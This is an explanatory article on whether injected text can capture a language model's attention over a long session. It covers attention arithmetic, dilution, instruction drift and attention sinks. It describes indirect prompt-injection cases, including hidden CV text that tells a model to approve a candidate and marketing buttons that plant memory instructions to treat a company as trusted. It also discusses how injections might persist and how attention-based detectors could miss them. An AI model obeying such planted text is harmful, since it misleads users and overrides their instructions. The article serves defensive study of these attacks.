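# Whether a crafted input can capture a language model's attention and dominate a long session

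## How attention works and what it would mean to dominate a session

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. Attention is the part of the model that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In chatbots, and still more in agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser in a loop, much of that earlier text comes from strangers' web pages, emails, product reviews and code. Some of it may be crafted input, which is text or other content that someone made to steer a model. Whether a crafted input can hold enough attention to steer the rest of a long session is partly a question about the arithmetic of attention and partly one about the model's behaviour, and people easily confuse the two.

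### From tokens to attention weights

A model can only work from the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, calls the window a "working memory", separate from the far larger body of text used in training. Both the input and the reply count towards the window's limit. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a limit of one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

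Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector in two steps. Attention first mixes in information from other tokens, and then a small network processes each token's vector separately.

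The mixing happens in several attention heads that run side by side. Each head has its own learned matrices, which turn every token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and values carry the material that moves between tokens. To update one token, the head compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of each available token $j$. The comparison yields a raw match score, the logit $s_j$. The softmax function then turns the logits into attention weights $w_j$, positive fractions that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values $v_j$:

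$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, 64 in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and they suspected that large values would make softmax's gradients so small that training would barely progress. They write the same computation for all tokens at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

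Suppose a head is updating the last token of "Answer in French", $d_k$ is 4, and the query's dot products with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2. The logits are then 2, 0 and 1. Each value is a single number here to keep the sums short.

| Token | Logit | $e^{s}$ | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| in | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |
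| French | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0.575. If we replace the middle token with one whose key matches the query much better, so that its logit is 3, and change nothing else, the weights become 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and the output drops to −0.420. The first token loses well over half its weight even though its logit hasn't changed, which is the sense in which tokens compete. The table also shows that a token's weight can differ from its contribution, since "French" gets about a quarter of the attention but adds nothing because its value is zero. Something similar happens in real models with attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that get a large weight regardless of their content.

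Masking limits which parts of a session a crafted input can affect. In the half of the original transformer that generates text, Vaswani and colleagues set the attention logits of later tokens to minus infinity, so each token gives zero weight to the tokens after it. Chat models still do this. A hidden note on a web page therefore cannot change how the model processes the instructions that came before it, only how it processes what comes after.

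A language model computes attention separately in many heads, so no single quantity measures "the model's attention". The half of the original transformer that generates text had six layers with eight heads each for attention over its own text, which makes 48 separate sets of weights for every token, and current models have many more. A span of text can receive nearly all the weight in one head and almost none in another. A span's attention share, the sum of the weights on its tokens, therefore depends on which heads the researchers looked at and how they averaged them.

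Softmax gives each attention head a new total weight of one for every new token, so attention is not a budget that gets used up over a session. A span that took 90% of a head's weight at one step does not automatically keep that share at the next. To hold attention through a session, the span would have to receive a large share again at each of many thousands of steps.

### One sequence for everything

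A chat window shows separate turns, but the model receives them as one string. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists what goes into it: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, the results that tools return, and the model's own earlier replies and reasoning. Software inserts role tags to mark where each part begins, though how well models follow those tags is a separate question. The formula above has no term for who wrote a token, so a sentence from the user and a sentence from a stranger's web page go through the same matrices and compete in the same softmax.

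The input already contains a good deal of text before the user types anything. Anthropic's illustration of a session with its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a system prompt of 4,200 tokens, 680 tokens of the agent's own notes from earlier sessions, and 280 tokens about the machine it is running on. Each turn's input then contains the whole conversation so far, including the model's replies, plus the new message, although Anthropic's system drops most of the model's reasoning from earlier turns. So a web page that an agent fetched on its second turn is normally still in the input on its fortieth, and it competes for attention at every step in between.

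Long sessions normally overflow the model's context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends compaction, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary, and the lighter step of clearing old tool results. Either could remove a crafted input from the context, but a summary could also carry its gist forward in the model's own words.

### Prompt injection

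That string can contain both trusted instructions, which come from the developer or user the model is meant to serve, and injected instructions, which sit in content the model was only meant to read. Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to act on untrusted text over the instructions it should follow. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, whose text joins the developer's more trusted instructions and overrides them. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation and instead alters an outside source, such as a web page or document, that the model later reads. The indirect form is more worrying for long sessions because the user has done nothing wrong and may never see the injected text.

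Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. They argued that feeding retrieved text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a stronger claim in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he compares the problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack entirely because a database can keep commands and data apart. He argues that a language model only ever processes text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, so a complete fix of that kind may never exist. Half a year later, Ariel Fogel of the software-security group OWASP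 still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate, the fraction of trials in which the model follows the injected instruction. The rate depends on both the model and the attacker, and it can vary enormously. Ye and colleagues note that leading models of late 2025 resisted nearly all the attacks in standard benchmarks, which replay a fixed set, but human testers who kept adapting their attacks succeeded nearly every time. Fixed attacks can therefore give good evidence that a model is vulnerable but only weak evidence that it is safe. Ye and colleagues also cite a May 2026 test in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. Both models have since had successors.

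### Four things "dominate" could mean

The weakest claim is that the crafted input receives most of the attention while the model produces a single token. For example, an assistant might be summarising a report in which someone has hidden a note addressed to AI systems. As the model generates the first word of its summary, some heads may put most of their weight on the note. Domination in this sense describes only the model's internals, so the summary could still be accurate and the user might never notice anything.

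A second meaning of "dominate" is to determine a single reply. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. If the model approves the candidate, the hidden text determined that reply. It could have done so without receiving most of the model's attention, and this result doesn't show that the text would affect the model's score for the next CV.

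A stronger claim is that an input can steer later turns. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to read a hotel's web page, then spends an hour with it planning flights, restaurants and day trips. A hidden note on the page would dominate the session in this third sense if the restaurant suggestions still leaned the way the hotel wanted forty minutes later. This is called persistence, which means that an input continues to influence later turns without being sent again. It could happen in at least two ways. The note is still in the text the model reads, so later tokens can draw on it directly. Or the note shaped an early reply and the model keeps building on that reply, as it would on anything else it had written, in which case it no longer needs to attend to the note.

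The fourth meaning is survival into later sessions, for which there is evidence from outside the laboratory. Many assistants now keep a memory, a store of saved facts and preferences that the software loads into new conversations. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injection could persist if the model copied it into such a store. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying this for marketing. Their websites carried "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, the researchers identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog and weeks later asks the same assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant recommends the company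 that planted the request.

Those 50 prompts are only attempts. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot. Attention also doesn't carry over between sessions, because each new session begins with a new string. A stored sentence does carry over, because the software inserts it again among the user's own preferences. An input can therefore persist after holding the model's attention only long enough for the model to save one line.

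### The argument in five premises

The claim that a crafted input can capture a session by capturing attention needs all of the following:

1. Attention is a limited budget, so whatever one span of text gains, the rest loses.
2. A crafted input can take a large share of that budget.
3. The share a span receives decides how far the model's behaviour follows it.
4. The input keeps its share as the context grows and more text competes with it.
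5. The effect lasts over later turns.

The first premise is true by construction if "budget" means that one head's weights for one token sum to one. Anthropic uses the phrase "attention budget" more loosely. Its engineers observe that models recall information less accurately as the context fills up, compare this to the limits of human working memory, and write that every new token depletes the budget by some amount. This analogy fairly describes how performance declines, but it doesn't specify which text is affected. The strict sense implies competition at every step but implies nothing about quality, so an argument that moves from the strict sense to the loose one needs further support.

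Premises 2 and 3 often appear together. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence for long contexts on the idea that when a model follows an instruction, the tokens of that instruction receive larger attention weights from the output. If that is right, high attention is a useful sign that the model is following an instruction, but it doesn't show that attention causes the model to follow it. Geng and colleagues also stress that an injected instruction is usually a very small part of a long context, so it could receive a large share of the attention only if the weight per token were very high.

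The third premise seems the most likely to fail. A model might follow a hidden note because it reads like something the user would write, even if the note doesn't receive an unusual share of attention. Long sessions would be no safer in that case, because attackers could still steer them by other means, and a defence that monitored attention might miss the attack.

Some of the evidence on premises 2 and 3 comes from detectors, programs that use a model's attention weights to score how likely an input is to contain an attack. Detectors are usually graded by AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless pages score 0.6 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't account for how rare attacks are,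 so if one page in ten thousand carries an injection, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Even a perfect score wouldn't settle premise 3, because it would show that attention looks different when an injection is present, and that difference could be a by-product of whatever made the model obey.

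## Attention share and how it shrinks as a session grows

The fourth premise is that a crafted input keeps its share of attention as the session fills with other text. In a simplified case, the softmax formula shows exactly how hard this is. The difficulty depends mostly on how far the input's logits exceed those of everything else in the context.

### The share of a fixed span

Suppose an attention head is updating one token near the end of a session. Earlier in the context sits a span of $P$ tokens, such as a hidden note on a web page, along with $N$ other tokens. Give every token outside the span the same logit $s$ and every token inside it the logit $s+g$, so that the span leads by $g$. In the softmax formula the factor $e^s$ then cancels:

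$$\text{share}=\frac{P\,e^{s+g}}{P\,e^{s+g}+N\,e^{s}}=\frac{P\,e^{g}}{P\,e^{g}+N}$$

The lead matters far more than the length. Doubling the length of the note has the same effect as adding 0.69 to its lead. For a note of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, the formula gives:

| Lead $g$ | Other tokens $N$ | $P\,e^g$ | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 14,841 | 59.7% |
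| 5 | 1,000,000 | 14,841 | 1.5% |

With no lead, the note receives attention in proportion to its length. With a lead of 5, each of the note's tokens weighs as much as 148 ordinary ones, so the note gets most of the attention when there are 10,000 other tokens. With a million other tokens, roughly a full context window for Claude Opus 5.5, the same lead gives the note 1.5% of the attention.

To hold half the attention, the note needs $Pe^g=N$, or a lead of $g=\ln(N/P)$. For a 100-token note, that lead is 4.6 with 10,000 other tokens and 9.2 with a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that a model trying to find one fact in a long text must sharpen its attention as the context grows, because any fixed lead eventually becomes too small. The same dilution gives only limited protection against injections, since in this example a session a hundred times longer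 only doubles the required lead.

Dilution is the fall in a fixed span's share of attention as more tokens enter the context. *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on steering long generated texts, defines it for a prefix of fixed length and derives that the prefix's share is inversely proportional to the total length when all logits follow the same distribution. Real logits don't, but the measured attention on the prefix was still fitted well by the curve $C/(t+D)$, where $t$ is the number of generated tokens and $C$ and $D$ are constants.

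### Which tokens do the diluting

The simplified case treats all other text as equally distracting. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives a more general formula for a single target token in a context of $L$ tokens, derived for attention whose logits depend only on relative position:

$$a_\star=\frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,\bar r}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,e^{-\mu}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average, over the other tokens, of $e$ raised to that token's logit minus the target's, and $\mu$ is the target's lead over its closest competitor. For a fixed query, every added token lowers the target's share. In a running session the share may not fall steadily, because each new token brings a new query and therefore new logits. If the conversation returns to hotels, for example, a note about hotels may regain some of its lead.

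Because $\bar r$ averages exponentials, a few strong competitors can outweigh thousands of weak ones. For example, the note with a lead of 5 among 10,000 other tokens has a 60% share. Adding a second passage of 100 tokens with the same lead reduces that share to 37%. It would take 14,841 ordinary tokens to cause the same reduction.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral filler, such as random numbers, or similar statements about codes, some of which gave the river a different number. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with neutral filler stayed at 96% or higher up to 32,000 tokens. With similar statements, it fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens and above.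 Nearly all the loss came from statements that contradicted the right answer. Statements that only shared its format did little harm in the shorter contexts where Liu could separate the two.

Liu also measured the attention share of the correct statement in the eight heads that attended to it most. The share was 51% to 77% when nothing surrounded the statement and 17% to 31% among the competing statements. Over 126,473 trials, a logarithmic function of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' loss, while the logarithm of context length explained at most 8%. Liu never changed the attention directly, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests that token count is a poor measure of how much an instruction's influence has weakened. One paragraph that contradicts the instruction might weaken it far more than a thousand pages of weather data would.

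On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the statement's share of attention fell to about 35%, then rose steeply. The model's attention to the evidence could apparently fall by around half without visibly changing its answers.

Attention can also spread out over the whole context. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) measures this by entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its weights more evenly. With ordinary full attention, mean entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. These values correspond to an even spread over about 85 and 1,180 tokens, so the effective number of attended tokens grew about fourteenfold while the context grew eightfold. Entropy changed much less in some alternative designs.

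Engineers can change the arithmetic itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames the spreading of softmax for failures to find the right document among very many, and studies corrections that take length into account. One of them multiplies every logit by $s\log N$, where $s$ is now a tuning constant. A lead of $g$ then becomes $s\,g\ln N$, and the formula for the share turns into

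$$\text{share}=\frac{P\,N^{sg}}{P\,N^{sg}+N}$$

If $sg$ is greater than 1, the share grows with the context instead of shrinking. This would help a model hold on to a trusted instruction from the start of a session, but it would be equally helpful to an injected instruction with the same lead. Dilution is therefore not guaranteed to be a permanent property of language models.

### From one head to a whole model

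The share formula describes a single head at a single step. Because a transformer has many layers, a crafted input could also influence a late token indirectly, through tokens in between that had absorbed some of its content. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) worked out how far this indirect route can offset dilution.

Xiang runs a model twice, with two different prompts followed by the same text, and compares the model's internal vectors at each token of that text. Any difference must come from the prompts, and Xiang calls it the prompt offset. The theorem limits how large the offset can be after $t$ further tokens, and the proof has four steps.

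First, in most current models, every attention logit lies between $-B$ and $B$ for some number $B$. This is because these models rescale each vector to a standard length before attention, and the learned matrices that produce queries and keys are fixed after training.

The dilution lemma follows. One token's logit can exceed another's by at most $2B$, so its weight can be at most $e^{2B}$ times as large. A query that sees $n$ tokens therefore gives any one of them at most $e^{2B}/n$ of its attention, and gives a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ others at most

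$$\frac{P\,e^{2B}}{P+t}$$

This is a slightly looser version of the share formula with the lead set to its maximum, $2B$. The lemma holds for any fixed set of tokens, including an instruction injected in the middle of a session.

In the direct path, a later token attends to the prompt itself. This is the only path in the first layer, because the later tokens are still identical in both runs and carry no information about the prompt. The offset after that layer is therefore at most a constant times $P/t$.

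From the second layer on there is also relay. Later tokens now carry traces of the prompt, and a token can pick up those traces by attending to them. If the trace at position $j$ is about $P/j$, its average over all positions up to $t$ is about $P\ln t/t$, which is larger than the direct contribution by a factor of $\ln t$. Each further layer can add one more such factor. For a model with $L$ layers, Xiang proves that

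$$\text{offset}\;\le\;C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where the constant $C_L$ depends on the model but not on the prompt or on $t$. In the limit, $t$ in the denominator beats any power of its logarithm, so the offset goes to zero. The proof also needs the rescaling step never to receive a vector close to zero, which Xiang checked on sample texts but did not prove in general.

The logarithms become negligible only in the limit. In a 12-layer model at 1,000 tokens, $(\ln t)^{11}$ is more than a billion. Xiang solved a simplified model with perfectly even attention and equal strength in every layer, and its offset decays with exactly $L-1$ powers of the logarithm, so the logarithms are not an artifact of the proof.

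### What the generated text can carry

The theorem compares runs that share the same later text, but in an actual session the prompt helps determine that text. A crafted input that changed the model's third reply would also change everything built on that reply. Xiang's bound doesn't cover this kind of influence.

In a small test, Xiang let models write freely and checked whether a simple classifier could identify, from a short window of the output, which of two prompts had started it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, phrasing or genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing gives 50%. The models kept writing in the prompt's language because the text before each new token was already in that language. In the shared-text experiments,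 by contrast, the internal trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a one-word change.

The models were tiny and the prompts came from only three hand-written scenes, but the distinction matters for long sessions. An injected instruction that changed the language, plan or subject of a session early on might keep affecting it long after the instruction's own attention share had become negligible. An instruction to use a particular word in a later reply would still depend on its own attention share.

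### How quickly small models forget

Xiang summarises the measured decay by an exponent $\alpha$, with the offset proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the distance from the prompt in tokens. Doubling the distance halves the offset if $\alpha$ is 1 and leaves 66% of it if $\alpha$ is 0.6. At 1,024 tokens after the prompt, the offset would be 1.6% of its size at 16 tokens if $\alpha$ is 1, and about 8% if $\alpha$ is 0.6.

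The exponent was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers and about 0.2 to 0.5 in networks with random weights, so training made the prompt's influence fade faster. In the untrained networks, relay barely decayed and carried most of the prompt's remaining influence at late positions. Training weakened relay early on.

A bigger difference between the prompts produced a bigger offset, but the offset faded at nearly the same rate. In layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m, the deepest layer Xiang measured in that model, two unrelated sentences gave an exponent of 0.70 and two that differed by one word gave 0.69. However, these were ordinary sentences, not ones written to attract attention.

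Xiang also tested whether dilution causes the decay, by adding a bonus to the prompt's logits that grew just fast enough to cancel the shrinkage expected under even attention. In the same layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Applying the same bonus to an equally long stretch of later text lowered it only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution causes most of the forgetting in this model, although the bonus also made the model worse at predicting text.

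These results come from Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, over at most 2,048 tokens of later text. The models used to measure the exponents had no training as chat assistants. Xiang leaves open whether larger models behave the same way and whether training on dialogue changes how fast a model forgets its system prompt. Extrapolating the exponents to a frontier model with a million tokens of context would be a guess.

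### Why the theorem does not rule out dominance

At the lengths current models can handle, the theorem does not rule out an input that dominates a long session.

The factor $e^{2B}$ can make the bound uninformative. Xiang shows that the lemma still holds with $2B$ replaced by the actual spread of the logits, which is the gap between the highest and lowest logit for a query. In untrained Pythia-160m the median spread was about 2, so the bound becomes informative within a few hundred tokens. In the trained model the median was 17 to 18 in the first three layers measured. Since $e^{17}$ is about 24 million, the bound for a span of 100 tokens drops below 100% only after some 2.4 billion further tokens. In deep layers the spread was at least 69, the most that the numerical precision could register, which makes the factor at least about $10^{30}$.

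An upper limit of more than 100% on an attention share doesn't rule anything out. A note of 100 tokens needs a logit lead of 9.2 to hold half of a head's attention among a million other tokens, and a spread of 17 is large enough to allow that. But the spread doesn't show that a crafted input can obtain such a lead, because it compares the highest logit with the lowest, while the lead in the share formula compares the note with typical text. Attention sinks also account for part of the spread.

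So the mathematics doesn't settle premise 4. An input with a fixed lead will eventually lose its share, but this could take far longer than any session lasts. The measurements are more informative than the bound, and they show ordinary prompts fading within hundreds of tokens. Xiang's experiments didn't test whether an input optimised to keep its lead would also fade.

### Instruction drift in real conversations

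In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in French or to be relentlessly cheerful. At each round, they asked one copy a test question and used a short program to score whether the answer still followed that copy's system prompt. Across 200 conversations, adherence declined substantially within eight rounds, an effect they called instruction drift.

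The copy under test also gradually took on the other copy's instruction, though it had never seen that instruction, only the messages the other copy wrote under it. Li and colleagues saw a security risk in this. The result also fits Xiang's later observation that text can carry an influence after the source of that influence has faded.

They suspected attention decay, meaning that the system prompt's share of attention falls as the conversation goes on. To check, they tracked one head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly flat while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Dilution with equal logits predicts a smooth decline at every token, so it can't be the whole explanation. Either the model's own tokens must have had low logits compared with the system prompt's, or the system prompt's logit advantage must have grown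 while the model wrote, and the other side's messages must have disrupted this pattern. Evidence from one head shows only that attention decay and drift occurred together. They also proposed a correction that adds attention to the system prompt.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift fluctuated around a steady level, which differed between models, rather than simply accumulating. They tested three open models on a rewriting task with increasingly awkward requests and on simulated customer conversations. They measured drift as the divergence between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that sticks to its goal. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of how well the responses fitted the goal by 16% to 27%.

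Dongre and colleagues interpret the steady level as an equilibrium with a restoring force, because high divergence on one turn tended to precede a fall on the next. But an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one even when values vary at random around a fixed average, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Reminders also had uneven effects, and the estimated equilibrium of LLaMA-3.1-70B rose slightly with them, from 14.8 to 15.7. Still, the experiments show that drift can level off over a short conversation and that reminders can partly reverse it.

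Models seem to follow instructions less accurately as conversations get longer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using constraints they had collected from real users, such as a ban on pronouns. When the user gave a single constraint at the start, accuracy in following it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. When the user added constraints one after another, up to three, accuracy fell by 63%. The test software dropped the oldest text once a conversation outgrew a model's context window, so some of the decline may have come from deletion rather than drift.

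When the user replaced the constraint partway through, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, but then often declined faster than it had after the first turn. A new constraint at that point competes with as much text as an old one does, so a large $N$ alone can't explain why models neglect the old constraint. For the share formula to account for the difference, recent instructions would need a larger lead.

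Newer and larger models still drift from an assigned persona. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models to play a student with ADHD in conversations of 28 turns. Language-model judges rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. Repeating the original description, or a short reminder of it, slowed the later decline by 22% to 38%. A separate model that identified which behaviours had faded and wrote a specific correction slowed it by 87%, but none of these methods stopped it.

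Leins and colleagues suggest why their result differs from the 2025 finding of a steady level. A customer who wants to change a flight keeps mentioning the flight, which may reinforce the model's goal, whereas a friend chatting about school never restates that the student has ADHD. However, the researchers did not measure attention, and they note that training could also cause the drift, because it rewards agreeable, socially expected behaviour and could pull a model away from an awkward character. Drift in behaviour alone is therefore not evidence that attention has been diluted.

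### Dilution weakens both sides

Authorship doesn't enter the share formula, so dilution affects trusted and injected instructions alike. Suppose a session contains a trusted instruction and an injected one, each 100 tokens long, with leads of 3 and 5 over the rest of the text. Their attention shares are:

| Other tokens | Trusted instruction | Injected instruction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 55.3% | 7.4 |
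| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.4 |

Both shares fall sharply, but their ratio stays at $e^{5-3}$ because the amount of other text cancels out. If the instructions' relative shares determine which one the model follows, a longer session offers no protection. If an instruction needs some minimum share to have any effect, as Liu's threshold suggests may be the case for facts, a longer session could make both ineffective and leave the model to follow whatever is more recent.

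The developer's instruction is usually the oldest text in the session, while an injected instruction arrives later, when a tool returns a page, and may benefit from being recent. But the developer can have the software repeat the trusted instruction every few turns. A web page that an agent reads once is repeated only if the model copies its content into its own replies or notes, and only multi-turn injection tests can show how often that happens.

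## Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that keep a large share of a head's attention even in a long text, where dilution should leave any single token with almost none. The usual sink is the first token, normally a start marker that software puts in front of every text. The marker has no meaning of its own, yet it often receives more attention than everything else in the context combined. Since one token can outweigh thousands of others, an attacker might hope to give an injected instruction the same advantage.

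### How researchers found them

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found sinks while trying to run long chats with less memory. A model normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the session, and one way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it was. With the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158, so the predictions were nearly useless. With the latest 1,020 tokens plus the first four tokens of the book, it was 5.40.

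The first four tokens of a book carry little information about text thousands of words later. When the researchers replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the tokens' meaning hardly mattered. Deleting them did damage because it removed a large part of the softmax denominator. If the first token holds 80% of a head's weight, deleting it multiplies every other weight by five, and the head's output no longer resembles what the rest of the model was trained to use.

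Sinks can be very large. Outside the two bottom layers of Llama-2-7B, the first token often received over half of the attention from the 4,096th token, which takes a logit lead of 8.3 under the share formula. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in the most extreme layer, according to *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), as cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found almost 80% of the attention on the start token for a typical prompt in Llama 405B.

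Given these figures, one should compare an instruction's attention share with the attention left over after the sink. If the sink takes 80% of a head's attention, an instruction with a 10% share gets half of the remainder.

### Why the weight collects on the first token

An attention head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the context is relevant to it. Xiao and colleagues proposed that the model learns during training to put this unneeded weight somewhere harmless. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it.

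"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested the idea by training small models with an extra token at the start of every text. Keeping this one token in the cache was enough for stable predictions, whereas an ordinary model needed several of its initial tokens. The ordinary model had apparently learned to use several tokens as attention sinks because its training texts did not all begin with the same token.

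Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, worked out how the first token obtains its high logit. Apart from a constant, the logit is the product of a query and a key, which depends on their lengths and on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$q\cdot k=\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta$$

In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key has a much smaller norm than other keys, which by itself would lower its attention logits. But the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which more than makes up for its small norm. Because this holds for queries of all kinds, the key works like a bias, adding a roughly constant amount to the first token's logit regardless of what the later token is about.

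The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average, so a head can put most of its attention weight there and output very little. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.05, and an instruction has a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 1. The sink then adds a vector of length 0.04 to the output, and the instruction adds one of length 0.10, although the sink received eight times as much attention.

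Two experiments support the view that sinks come from unneeded attention weight. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which doesn't force the weights to sum to one. They found no sinks in models of up to one billion parameters. Rizwan and colleagues kept softmax but changed the training task. When they trained a tiny model to predict the next token at every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention on average. When they trained the same design only to answer a question at the end of the text, the first token received 4.9%, and the model answered equally well. The second model rarely had to produce an output at a position with nothing relevant before it, so it had little unneeded weight.

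Attention sinks form during pretraining, and later chat training hardly changes them. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99.0% of heads in the base version of LLaMA3-8B had a sink, compared with 98.9% in the chat version.

### What sinks do for a model

The simplest explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head do nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token, which acts as the sink. In their example, the start token has the smallest value vector, so attending to it barely changes anything.

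Barbero and colleagues also give a reason why doing nothing is useful. Over many layers and a long text, attention can mix the tokens' vectors so thoroughly that the model loses the differences between them, a problem they call over-mixing. They prove that one token's influence on another is limited by the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the attention weights along each path. The first token attends only to itself, so no path from a later token can run through it. If a sink takes 80% of the weight in each of two successive attention steps, the paths that use both steps carry in total at most 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of what they could carry without it.

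To check this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how the other tokens' vectors changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts, and they confirmed these predictions using the Llama 3.1 family and their own models.

Under this account, a sink is a poor template for an attack because sinks limit how far any text's influence spreads, whether the text is the developer's instructions or a stranger's web page. That limit should also apply to influence relayed through intermediate tokens, which Xiang's theorem allows for.

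For one kind of task, a softmax model cannot work without a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers sequences that contain a start token, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the content so far. At every other position it must output zero. The proof for a single layer assumes that there is no sink and derives a contradiction:

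1. At some position where the output must be zero, a substantial part of the weight then falls on tokens with content.
2. The output can only be close to zero there if the value matrix turns the content of those tokens into almost nothing.
3. The same matrix applies at the trigger, so the model can no longer tell apart sequences with different content, and it gets the average wrong.

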